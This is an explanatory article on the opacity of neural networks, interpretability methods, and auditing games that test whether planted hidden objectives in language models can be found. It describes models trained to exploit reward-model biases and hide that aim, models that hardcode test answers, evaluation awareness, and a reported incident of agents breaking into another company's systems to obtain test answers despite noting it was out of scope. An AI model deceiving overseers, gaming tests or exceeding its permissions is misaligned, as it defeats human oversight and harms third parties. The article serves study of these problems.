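# Opacity of neural networks as a shared cause of AI misalignment, misuse and loss of human oversight

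## What does it mean to call a neural network opaque?

A trained neural network is opaque if people cannot tell from the numbers inside it what it has learned or why it produces an output. Every large language model in wide use is opaque, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers can observe what a model does and score it on tests, but they cannot tell from its internals what it aims at or everything it can do. Interpretability research tries to change this by explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

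People have blamed opacity for very different dangers. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei blames it both for the fear that models will pursue aims their developers did not intend, known as misalignment, and for the difficulty of stopping people from using models to make biological or cyber weapons. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Others worry that people will gradually lose their understanding of, and influence over, institutions that come to rely on AI.

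### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a very long chain of simple arithmetic. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a list of numbers that layer after layer then transforms. One basic unit in these layers is the neuron. It takes in numbers from earlier in the network, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve:

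$$a = \phi(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n)$$

The $x$ values are the inputs, the $w$ values are the weights, and $a$ is the neuron's activation. The weights stay the same whatever the input text, while activations change with every token. Researchers say that a neuron "fires" when its activation is far from zero. The network's final output is a probability for each possible next token.

The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds the network text, compares the network's prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error (the "loss"). It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Later stages of training adjust the weights in a similar way to reward some kinds of answer over others. No one chooses the value of a weight or decides what a given neuron will respond to.

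A food delivery app, to take Amodei's example of ordinary software, lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that behaviour in, and a programmer who wants to change it can find the lines. Large programs do baffle the people who maintain them, but each behaviour still comes from code that somebody wrote for others to read. When a language model summarises a financial document, no programmer has written lines that make it pick one word over another. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who did much to start the detailed study of network internals, likes to say that these systems are grown more than they are built. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, researchers completely understand the arithmetic of each neuron but not why all that arithmetic produces the network's behaviour.

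### Unreadable, secret, or too hard to follow

"Opaque" has at least two other common meanings, and people often confuse them when arguing about AI. In a 2016 article on machine learning algorithms, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, the public's lack of technical training, and the way machine learning works at scale, which specialists cannot follow either.

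A bank's credit formula with ten terms can be opaque to an applicant even though the bank understands it. If the bank keeps the formula secret, disclosure would solve the problem. If the applicant has the formula but lacks the algebra or the time to work through it, someone with the expertise or the time can help. Neither remedy does much for a neural network. Anyone can download every number in open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, but the people who have done so still cannot interpret them. Outsiders cannot get Claude's weights, and Anthropic, which has them, cannot interpret them either.

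In the strict sense, opacity means only that a neural network is unreadable. Secrecy and lack of expertise have their own remedies, and both would remain even if interpretability fully succeeded, since a company could keep a perfect explanation of its model secret or publish one too long for anyone to read.

### Features and superposition

The obvious way to interpret a network is to record what makes each neuron fire. This worked rather well on early image-recognition models. Amodei recounts that researchers found a neuron for cars and could see that it drew on neurons for wheels in the lower part of the picture. The same approach seemed to fail on language models, where some neurons had a clear meaning but most appeared to fire on a mix of unrelated words and ideas.

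The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept to a combination of neurons. Researchers call the pattern that represents one concept a feature. In an example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Neuron 1 fires for both cats and chairs, so an observer can learn very little from it alone.

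With three neurons, representing each concept by a pair of neurons saves nothing, but the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of neurons, so 100 neurons have 4,950 pairs. The drawback is interference. If a sentence mentions a cat on a chair, all three neurons fire, so the pattern for "bread" is also present. The network can still work as long as most concepts are absent from most sentences, because such collisions are then rare. It is harder for someone to interpret the network from outside, because there is no record of which combinations represent which concepts.

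### What the main tools produce

A probe scores a model's activations for one property that the researcher chose in advance. The researcher runs labeled texts, such as truthful and untruthful statements, through the model, saves the activations at some layer, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier can then score how "untruthful" the activations look on new text. Probes take little compute, but they measure only the property that the labels capture. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, not whether the model uses it.

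A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the model's activations as a sum of fixed patterns, $x \approx f_1d_1 + f_2d_2 + \dots$, under a penalty that keeps nearly all the $f$ values at zero for any one token. Each pattern $d$ is a candidate feature. It comes without a label, so a person or another AI model labels it by looking at the texts where it is strongest. Anthropic has found features for hedging or hesitating and for genres of music that express discontent. It extracted more than 30 million features from one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, although Amodei thinks that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. Features can also be used to change a model's behavior. When Anthropic amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

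A circuit trace produces a diagram of the steps a model takes to reach an output. Its nodes are features (or neurons), and its arrows show which ones raise or lower the activation of others. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the trace, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". When Amodei wrote, researchers had found only a small number of circuits, mostly by hand, out of the millions they expected a model to contain.

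A natural language autoencoder describes a single activation in a paragraph of ordinary prose. It uses two additional copies of the model being studied (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for a close match. On a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect match, the paper's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

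That reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers tested them by intervening on the model. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, the upcoming rhyme. They then edited the description to be about a mouse, converted the edit back into numbers and added those to the model's activations. The rhyme changed in roughly half of the attempts, most often to "mouse" or "house".

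The descriptions also contain made-up details, such as a phrase about wearing a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, points out that false statements about the model's internal reasoning are harder to catch than false statements about the text. The method also takes a lot of computation because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation, far more text than the passage it explains.

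Plausible output from any of these tools is weak evidence that the tool has worked. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics showed apparent responses to social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper cites reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can produce sensible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Tests that predict or change a model's behaviour, like the one with the rabbit, are therefore stronger evidence than a convincing label.

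### How much researchers can read in late 2026

The biggest recent change concerns neurons, which most of the field had given up on. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and the median neuron in its small test model scored 0 out of a possible 14 for interpretability. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that this had been a misreading, due largely to poor tools and to design flaws in older networks. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Its preliminary audits of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain a mystery. (A neuron can fire above or below zero, and each direction counts as a pole.)

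On this account, much of the apparent jumble arises as a neuron's responses spread from one starting point. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then came to respond to "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata offers the 90% figure as a rough guide, since it depends on what counts as one thing and how many weak firings the auditor includes.

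*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), also from Goodfire, gave firmer numbers for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron, and another model could use a description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though. In a harder test, which covered only strong activations, replacing a neuron with a simulation based on its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

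Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar view at Anthropic by examining what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on text about password cracking and on text about the Gospels, so it seems to mix unrelated concepts. In both cases, however, it pushes the model towards the word "John", for the cracking tool John the Ripper and for the evangelist. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

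The claim that single neurons are mostly gibberish no longer looks right, at least for open models. It is unknown whether this is also true of the leading companies' own models, whose designs are not public, as the LessWrong contributor testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. In the press report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, calls the work interesting but not a major update, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts researchers' understanding of the inner workings of top models at less than 0.01%. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because Cammarata's is the share of neurons with a nameable role, while Hilton's is the share of the whole computation that anyone can explain.

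### Why readable parts do not make a readable whole

The number of neurons involved is part of the trouble. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) uses the same 2.9% allowance and measures how many neurons 23 open models need for each token. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the count rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A 100-token paragraph in the largest model therefore needs about 29 million neuron activations, each perhaps with a sensible label. The group has not yet tested the 90% estimate itself.

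The connections are a separate obstacle. Layers communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. The list is short compared with the number of concepts that must pass through it, and *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that superposition occurs there even if it doesn't occur in the neurons. This would explain why the connections can be hard to interpret even when the neurons are not. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies one consequence, which is that two components that never act together on real text can still have a large weight between them because so many concepts share the residual stream. Anyone who treated every large weight as part of the mechanism would include connections that do nothing or slightly harm the model's performance.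 Real connections are hard enough to tell from spurious ones that the study used a network with a single layer.

Knowledge is spread out as well. Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after changes to many neurons, although those neurons do tend to represent related concepts. An explanation of one answer therefore has to describe how hundreds or thousands of readable pieces combined, and it applies only to that answer. The most important safety questions are broader, such as whether a model has a concealed aim. Ruling that out means accounting for all the model's connections and every input it might meet, and a correct label on every neuron would not be enough. Interpretability tools have helped researchers find some flaws that colleagues planted in test models, but this is an easier task because the researchers know that something is wrong.

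## Why might one cause raise several risks at once?

Opacity makes concealed aims hard to find, which would be a serious problem on its own. In April 2025, Amodei argued that many of AI's risks stem from opacity and would be "much easier to address" if models were interpretable. If he is right, interpretability research could reduce several quite different risks at once.

Amodei's main example of a risk from opacity is misalignment. Developers who cannot see a model's mechanisms cannot predict harmful behaviour that nobody intended, so they struggle to rule it out. Questioning the model helps little when they are looking for deception, and Amodei compares it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. On misuse, he says that users have a huge number of ways to trick a model into giving dangerous help ("jailbreaks"), and that developers can discover these only by trial. If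 developers could look inside the model, they might block jailbreaks systematically and learn what dangerous knowledge it has. Amodei also blames opacity for keeping AI out of work where mistakes have serious consequences, and for making it hard to judge whether an AI system is sentient. He does not list the erosion of human oversight, so anyone who adds it is extending his argument.

### The steps in the argument

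For interpretability to lower a risk in the way Amodei hopes, three things have to be true:

1. The risk persists partly because people cannot see something inside the model.
2. Seeing it would allow them to act.
3. They would in fact act.

AI developers say they have trouble seeing what their models are doing. Axios journalists VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Behind the Curtain* that the people building AI admit they cannot fully control it because they do not fully understand it. The statements they quote are narrower. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that "no one fully understands the consequences of this", which is more about AI's effects on the world than about what happens inside a network. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that checking models for misalignment is starting to get really hard and that the field will need new techniques, such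 as ones based on interpretability. VandeHei and Allen also report that every leading lab now has a team working out what its own AI is doing, which is perhaps better evidence of the difficulty than any quotation.

*AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports a warning from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that the thoughts of AI models will keep getting harder to monitor. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read that text without interpretability tools. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does so less often than earlier models, although OpenAI says it did not intend this. If models write down less of their reasoning, each risk will depend more on whether people can read the models' activations.

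It is less clear that seeing a fault would let developers fix it. Amodei's analogy of a doctor who scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again assumes that the drug already exists. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), developers still align models through further training and choice of data, not by acting on an understanding of the models' mechanisms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls the assumption that such understanding makes systems safer "largely untested". Amodei also warns developers against training a model directly on what interpretability tools report, because the tools would then no longer be an independent check.

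These doubts matter less than they might seem to, because a developer who finds a hidden aim in a model does not need to know how to remove it. The developer can retrain the model or decide not to release it. Both responses are crude, but they require only detecting the aim.

Whether companies would hold a model back depends on money and politics. In a footnote to the 2025 essay, Amodei doubted that any slowdown was possible, even among companies in democratic countries, because AI is worth so much. He thought truly compelling evidence of danger might make one barely possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. He was still pessimistic in a later essay, quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column in January 2026, in which he calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will find it very hard to restrain.

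Companies do sometimes act when the evidence of misalignment is plain enough, even if it doesn't come from interpretability. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving a coding test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers. One agent had written that the break-in was "outside intended scope" and went ahead anyway. VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI then slowed its most advanced training to strengthen security. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave the incident as one of two reasons for slowing the whole industry. The evidence consisted of the attack itself and the agents' written reasoning, so nobody had to examine the models' internal activations to obtain it. Some misalignment can be detected without interpretability, though in this case only after the agents had done the harm.

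### Opacity as a risk factor

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, from risk factors. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) explains that a risk factor, in Ord's sense, is a situation or event that may not be an existential risk itself but can raise the probability of an existential catastrophe. Ord borrowed the approach from public health, where researchers count deaths from heart disease but also ask how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked.

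Toby Ord's main example of a risk factor is war between great powers. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he imagines a button that would rule out such a war for a century. He guesses that pressing it would remove about a tenth of all existential risk. Since he puts the total at one in six, that is a reduction of about one in 60, far more than the risk from asteroids. Risk factors overlap, so removing one leaves less risk for removing another to eliminate. Their shares of the total risk therefore need not add up to one.

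Ord also explains how something can be a large risk factor without causing a catastrophe itself. He suggests that the main way climate change adds to risk might be by straining governments enough to raise the biggest risks, such as AI and engineered pandemics, by perhaps a tenth. The importance of opacity likewise depends heavily on how likely the catastrophes it affects already are. If misalignment is the largest of the three risks, opacity could be a major risk factor even if it had almost no effect on misuse or loss of oversight.

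Ord calls the idea of a risk factor dangerous. Almost anything worthwhile, even better education, can count as lowering existential risk a little, and people may use that as a reason to do generic good work instead of neglected work on particular dangers. "Understanding AI better" is vague enough to be used this way. To call opacity a risk factor for misuse or loss of oversight, one should be able to say how it raises that risk and roughly by how much. Ord's button is also harder to apply to opacity than to war, because a button that made every model readable would also let people who want to strip out safeguards read them.

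### Causing a danger or letting it go unnoticed

Faulty wiring and a missing smoke alarm both make a death by fire more likely, but the wiring can start the fire, while the missing alarm only leaves people asleep as it spreads. The usual vocabulary of risk does not separate the two. Under the standard definition quoted in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a "risk source" is any element that can give rise to risk "alone or in combination", which covers the wiring and arguably the missing alarm. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) comes closer to separating them, with a worksheet on which researchers state whether their work reduces a hazard directly or only affects contributing factors. The difference matters because an alarm helps only when people do not already know about the fire and can do something once they hear the alarm.

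Opacity mostly makes misalignment harder to detect. Training could give even a perfectly readable model an unintended aim, but its developers would have a chance of finding that aim before release. Opacity probably also helps cause misalignment. When developers can judge a model only by its outputs, training may, as Amodei notes, reward it for appearing aligned when it is not.

Misuse begins with people who want to cause harm, and a capable model makes them more dangerous. Opacity keeps developers from noticing gaps in their safeguards until someone exploits them. But much of the danger is already known. VandeHei and Allen write that the big AI companies know their systems can carry out potentially catastrophic cyberattacks, and the companies did not need interpretability to learn this. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards. Inspecting a model might persuade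 its developer not to publish the weights, but it can't affect copies that people already have.

Unlike with misalignment and misuse, opacity is part of the harm itself when humans lose oversight. If a bank relies on a model to turn down a mortgage and nobody there can explain why, people have already lost a little understanding, whether or not the opacity hides a worse problem. But most of the loss of oversight probably has other causes. Staff stop making the decisions themselves, the institution comes to depend on the system, and fewer people are in a position to overrule it. All of that could happen with ordinary, readable software.

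Opacity may even slow the loss of human oversight. Amodei gives mortgage assessment as an example of a field where the law requires explanations and so keeps uninterpretable models out. He counts this as a drawback of opacity, and it is one for banks, but better interpretability would also remove an obstacle to handing decisions to machines.

### Dangers that remain when everything is readable

People can misuse a system, or be shut out of its decisions, even when it is well understood. The engineers who build a nuclear warhead understand it thoroughly, but that does not limit the person who orders its use. An AI model could be just as well understood and still help a terrorist if its owner allowed it or someone stole it. A government office could publish every rule it follows and the reason for every decision, yet give people who object no one to appeal to.

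This does not refute Amodei, who claims only that opacity causes "many" risks and that interpretability would make them "easier to address". Opacity can be a cause of these risks even if they also arise without it, just as smoking causes lung cancer although people who have never smoked also get it. But the warhead and office examples show that much of the risk of misuse and erosion of human oversight would remain even with perfect inspection.

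Amodei's later writing is consistent with this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that misuse of a system depends on its safeguards and how developers test them, while loss of control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they will hold it back. He mentions looking inside only in connection with loss of control. The January essay that Axios reported on also warns about authoritarian governments and about AI companies that might use their products to manipulate millions of users. Neither danger depends on ignorance of how the models work, and a government could use a surveillance system more effectively if it understood the system better.

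### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula puts these points together. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured them. Suppose that better interpretability cuts a risk by the proportion

$$\text{cut} = s \times d \times a$$

where $s$ is the share of the risk that runs through failure to inspect, $d$ is the added chance of detecting the problem, beyond what other tests would catch, and $a$ is the chance that detection leads to effective action. Let $d = 0.5$ and $a = 0.8$ for every risk, so that half of the otherwise missed problems come to light and developers deal with four in five of those.

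| Risk | $s$ | Cut in the risk | Level left (start = 1) | Later rise that would cancel the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 0.6 | 24% | 0.76 | about 32% |
| Misuse | 0.3 | 12% | 0.88 | about 14% |
| Erosion | 0.1 | 4% | 0.96 | about 4% |

All three risks fall, so opacity is a shared driver in this example, but the effect on misalignment is six times the effect on erosion of oversight. The last column shows how little it would take to cancel the smaller reductions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that people could use interpretability tools to remove a model's safety mechanisms. If the same research made misuse 15% more likely, that risk would end at 0.88 × 1.15 = 1.012 times its starting level, slightly higher than before, while misalignment would still be down by 24%.

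The value of $a$, the share of detected problems that companies act on, matters as much as the value of $d$. If companies acted on one detected problem in five instead of four in five, every cut would shrink to a quarter of its size, and misalignment would fall by only 6%. This reflects a distinction that Ord draws about climate change. Cutting emissions lowered the risk, whereas learning that the climate is less sensitive than scientists had feared only showed that the risk had been lower all along. Similarly, a clean scan of a model can justify more confidence but doesn't make the model safer. A scan that finds a fault reduces the danger only if someone responds.

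Researchers disagree about how high $d$ could go. Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 implies a high value, at least within the company. Nanda, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, does not expect current research, including interpretability, to produce highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems, but he still thinks interpretability is worth investing in. The value could also be negative. Suppose ordinary tests catch a fault 30% of the time, and a company replaces them with a scan that catches it 20% of the time because the scan seems more scientific. Then $d$ is −0.1, and with $s = 0.6$ and $a = 0.8$ the risk of misalignment rises by about 5%.

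Using the same $d$ for all three risks is probably the most generous assumption in the example. Finding a concealed aim, finding a jailbreak and explaining a refused mortgage are different tasks that may need different tools. A probe that detects deception could raise $d$ for misalignment while leaving it at zero for the other two.

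## Can hidden goals be found by looking inside a model?

Researchers have started to run experiments that measure how likely misalignment is to be detected. They train an unwanted aim into a model, give the model to people or AI agents who don't know the aim, and count how often these investigators find it. This test is called an auditing game, and the altered model is called a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. Investigators have found planted aims fairly often. Looking inside the model has helped them less than one might hope, and it has helped least with the models that hid their aims best.

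### Why good behaviour cannot settle it

When a company trains a model by rewarding answers that a grader likes, it may get a model that tries to help people or a model that tries to please graders. Wherever graders reward real help, both models give the same answers, so a tester can't tell them apart from those answers, however many there are. Their answers differ only when helping people conflicts with pleasing graders, and the tester has to think of such cases beforehand.

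Some aims also show up only in rare circumstances. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses its model Claude Mythos Preview, contrasts a model that pursues one unwanted aim almost everywhere with a model that turns harmful only on a narrow range of inputs. Anthropic considers the pervasive aim more dangerous but easier to catch, because so many inputs would bring it out. A model with a narrow flaw can pass even hostile tests because it is harmless outside that range.

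The hardest case is a model that can tell a test from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness, because it could behave well in every test whatever its aims. Anthropic accepts that a model might in principle also do nothing wrong for months after release to avoid detection. The company thinks this very unlikely for models up to Claude Opus 4.6 because it judges them too bad at keeping secrets. In one of its tests, a model receives a password and an order never to reveal it, and an automated questioner tries to extract it. None of the recent models kept the password reliably over long conversations.

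How much a clean record should reassure anyone depends on how a model with a hidden aim would have behaved in the same tests. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

$$\frac{P(\text{aim} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{no aim} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{aim})}{P(\text{no aim})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aim})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{no aim})}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden aim and that a model without one always passes its tests. If half of the models with a hidden aim would fail, a pass lowers the probability to about 5%. If 95% of them would recognise the tests and pass, a pass lowers it only to about 9.5%. Running more tests of the same kind adds little, because a model that recognised one would probably recognise the rest.

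### The first auditing game

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which described a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that they had trained to exploit its graders. Such graders are usually other AI models, called reward models. They first trained Haiku on invented documents about a study, supposedly from Oxford, that listed 52 biases common to all reward models. Some were harmless, such as favouring chocolate in recipes, but others could do damage, such as marking down advice to see a doctor. They then trained Haiku to act on 47 of the biases and conceal why. They left out the other five to test whether it had learned only specific habits or the general aim of doing whatever graders favour.

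Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what its makers had done to it. Three found the hidden objective. The team that failed could only send the model messages and read its replies, while the others could also study its weights and training data.

The losing team lacked the training data as well as the weights, so the game cannot show whether looking inside the model made the difference. Later work suggests that the data mattered a great deal. AI agents could solve the game with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that splits activations into candidate features, if it was trained on the same data as the model, but not if its training data left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the tool works as a complicated search engine for incriminating training documents, which might not exist for a real model.

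Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the flawed model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B so that anyone could study it (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). Their version also exploited biases left out of its reward training, which is good evidence of a general aim. At first it readily confessed this aim. After further training to conceal it, the model almost never confessed, even when the automated questioner already knew the secret or could write the opening words of the model's reply.

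Two tricks that had partly worked on the original model failed on this one. Both got around the trained assistant by asking the model to write someone else's words, such as the user's next message. But inside the model, one sparse-autoencoder feature was still active when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, wrote needless decimal places or urged people to vote, and also on the documents about the Oxford study. In ordinary Llama, however, the same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry. The researchers were not sure that an auditing team would have understood what the feature meant.

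### Planted flaws in 56 models

A single doctored model cannot show which tools work in general, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. These include flattering every user, leaning towards Russia's interests when discussing policy, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. The researchers planted each behaviour with either thousands of sample conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method that only showed them evasive replies or a harsher one that also penalised confessions. The 56 models cover every combination of behaviour, planting method and hiding method.

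The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the suspect model and, depending on the run, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone and 58.0% with the best extra tool. This was a black-box tool, meaning it used only the model's inputs and outputs. It gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual conversation format, so the model no longer answers as an assistant. A second AI model writes a varied batch of openings and returns all the continuations to the investigator.

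White-box tools also use a model's weights or activations. The ones in this study included sparse autoencoders, steering (adding numbers to the activations to push the model in some direction) and activation oracles, which are AI models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On average they helped only with the easiest type of model:

| How the researchers planted the flaw | Concealment training | Average effect of white-box tools on success |
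|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Milder | Little change, at about 34% |
| Documents | Harsher | Down 3.5 percentage points |
| Demonstrations | Harsher | Down 3.8 percentage points |

Even the black-box tools helped little on the hardest type of model (bottom row). The agent did worse with nine of the 12 extra tools than with plain chat, and none improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which type most resembles a future model that has acquired an unwanted goal in ordinary training, so a tool's success on the easy models is weak evidence that it would work on such a model.

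The headline figures come from a lenient test. It allowed ten guesses, which is a lot when a real auditor must decide whether to halt a release. The agent also knew that every model had something wrong with it, so the experiment could not show how often an investigator would wrongly flag a sound model.

### When the tool has the answer and the investigator misses it

Some of the tools in AuditBench gave the agent good evidence that it failed to use. One of the models cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that merely returns the answers the tests expect. When the agent examined this model with a sparse autoencoder, it got a feature labelled as concerning the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint. But the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for the cheating. A correct suspicion is easy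 to check, but the tool had supplied only a topic, which was consistent with many different suspicions.

Agents also often left good tools unused. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion without the helper model, the agent never used the tool. Agents without the helper succeeded only about 15% of the time on flaws that agents with it found reliably. Much of the gain to 58.0% therefore came from no longer leaving the agent to decide whether to use the tool.

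A noisy tool can be worse than none. Steering a model towards honesty made it admit to faults that it did not have, and the agent investigating it followed these false leads. The agent's success rate was 22.3%, compared with 35.5% when it used chat alone. Confessions obtained by adjusting a model's activations may therefore be false.

Interpretability tools did sometimes give the agent the clue it needed. One model argues against regulating AI, but only when a user brings up specific legislation. On one version of this model, the agent identified the behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because features about government and regulation prompted it to ask about policy. With each of two black-box tools, it succeeded in 15. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap between tools and agents may narrow as agents become more capable. Haiku 4.5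 had only modest investigative ability even in February 2026, so these success rates probably understate what a current model could do with the same evidence.

Unlike the agent, developers usually have an earlier version of the model to compare. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) gives both versions the same ordinary web text and records which words the newer one has become more likely to produce. A model trained on documents about baking cakes may favour the word "cake" even where the text has nothing to do with cakes. On models with many planted biases, a single pass turned up words related to about a third of them. The method needs only the models' scores for each possible next token, so it hardly counts as looking inside. It narrows the search, but an auditor still has to work out what the words mean. Auditors did much worse in a separate game about models that conceal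 their abilities, classifying only one of five correctly.

### Reading the aim directly from the activations

In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a paragraph of prose, on the Haiku model from the first auditing game, to see whether an investigator could find its aim without the training data. They trained the autoencoder only on general text, without the invented Oxford documents, and gave it to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, the agent had to show that the model's odd habits exploited biases the model had learned about, not just list the habits.

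Anthropic reports that agents with the autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without it won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. That is at least a fourfold improvement on a task where earlier tools had depended on the data. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the autoencoder over the reply, and found descriptions of the habit as an instance of known reward-model bias. The best-equipped agents still failed at least 85% of the time on a flaw that the researchers already knew was there.

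Some details make the result less general than it looks. The autoencoder read activations from just before the midpoint of the network, where earlier work had located the relevant feature. Autoencoders trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned particular biases but not the idea of pleasing a reward model, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which depth to choose. The autoencoder also started as a copy of the suspect model, so it may have retained some of that model's information about the Oxford study. This is less of an objection, because a developer would do the same in a real audit. Finally, the autoencoder added nothing when agents could search the documents used in the model's first stage of training. They often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately.

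### Does the model know it is a test?

The same tool offers some evidence on evaluation awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the autoencoder describe the activations at 50 random points in each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses, and flagged the response if even one description referred to a test. This flagged 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, but under 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. The figure was 16% in a safety test that gives the model a chance to do something destructive while coding, such as deleting important files, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

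Researchers can't directly check what the model registered, so they tested whether the measure changed when it should. They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to resemble ordinary requests, and the flagged share fell or stayed the same in every one. They also pushed the model's activations towards or away from a pattern associated with being tested, and the share rose or fell to match. These checks support the comparison between tests and real use, but 26% is still not a probability, and the choice of 50 points is arbitrary. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the tool flagged fewer responses than had openly mentioned a test. This was apparently because the 50 points often missed the short passage where the model mentioned it.

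It also matters what the model recognises. Some of the descriptions named SWE-bench. Recognising a well-known benchmark is less worrying than recognising a trap, because it gives a model no obvious reason to behave deceptively. The blackmail test is closer to the real concern. There, the autoencoder described one response as treating the scenario as "designed to manipulate me", while the model's written reasoning contained no suspicion. If models behave well partly because they recognise such traps, their test results make them look safer than they are.

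All of these findings are less certain because the tool invents details. When the researchers checked its descriptions against the text, a substantial share of the claims were false, and this share did not fall during training. Claims about the general theme of a passage were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes in the descriptions and confirm findings by other means. They have to assume that these patterns also apply to claims about the model's aims.

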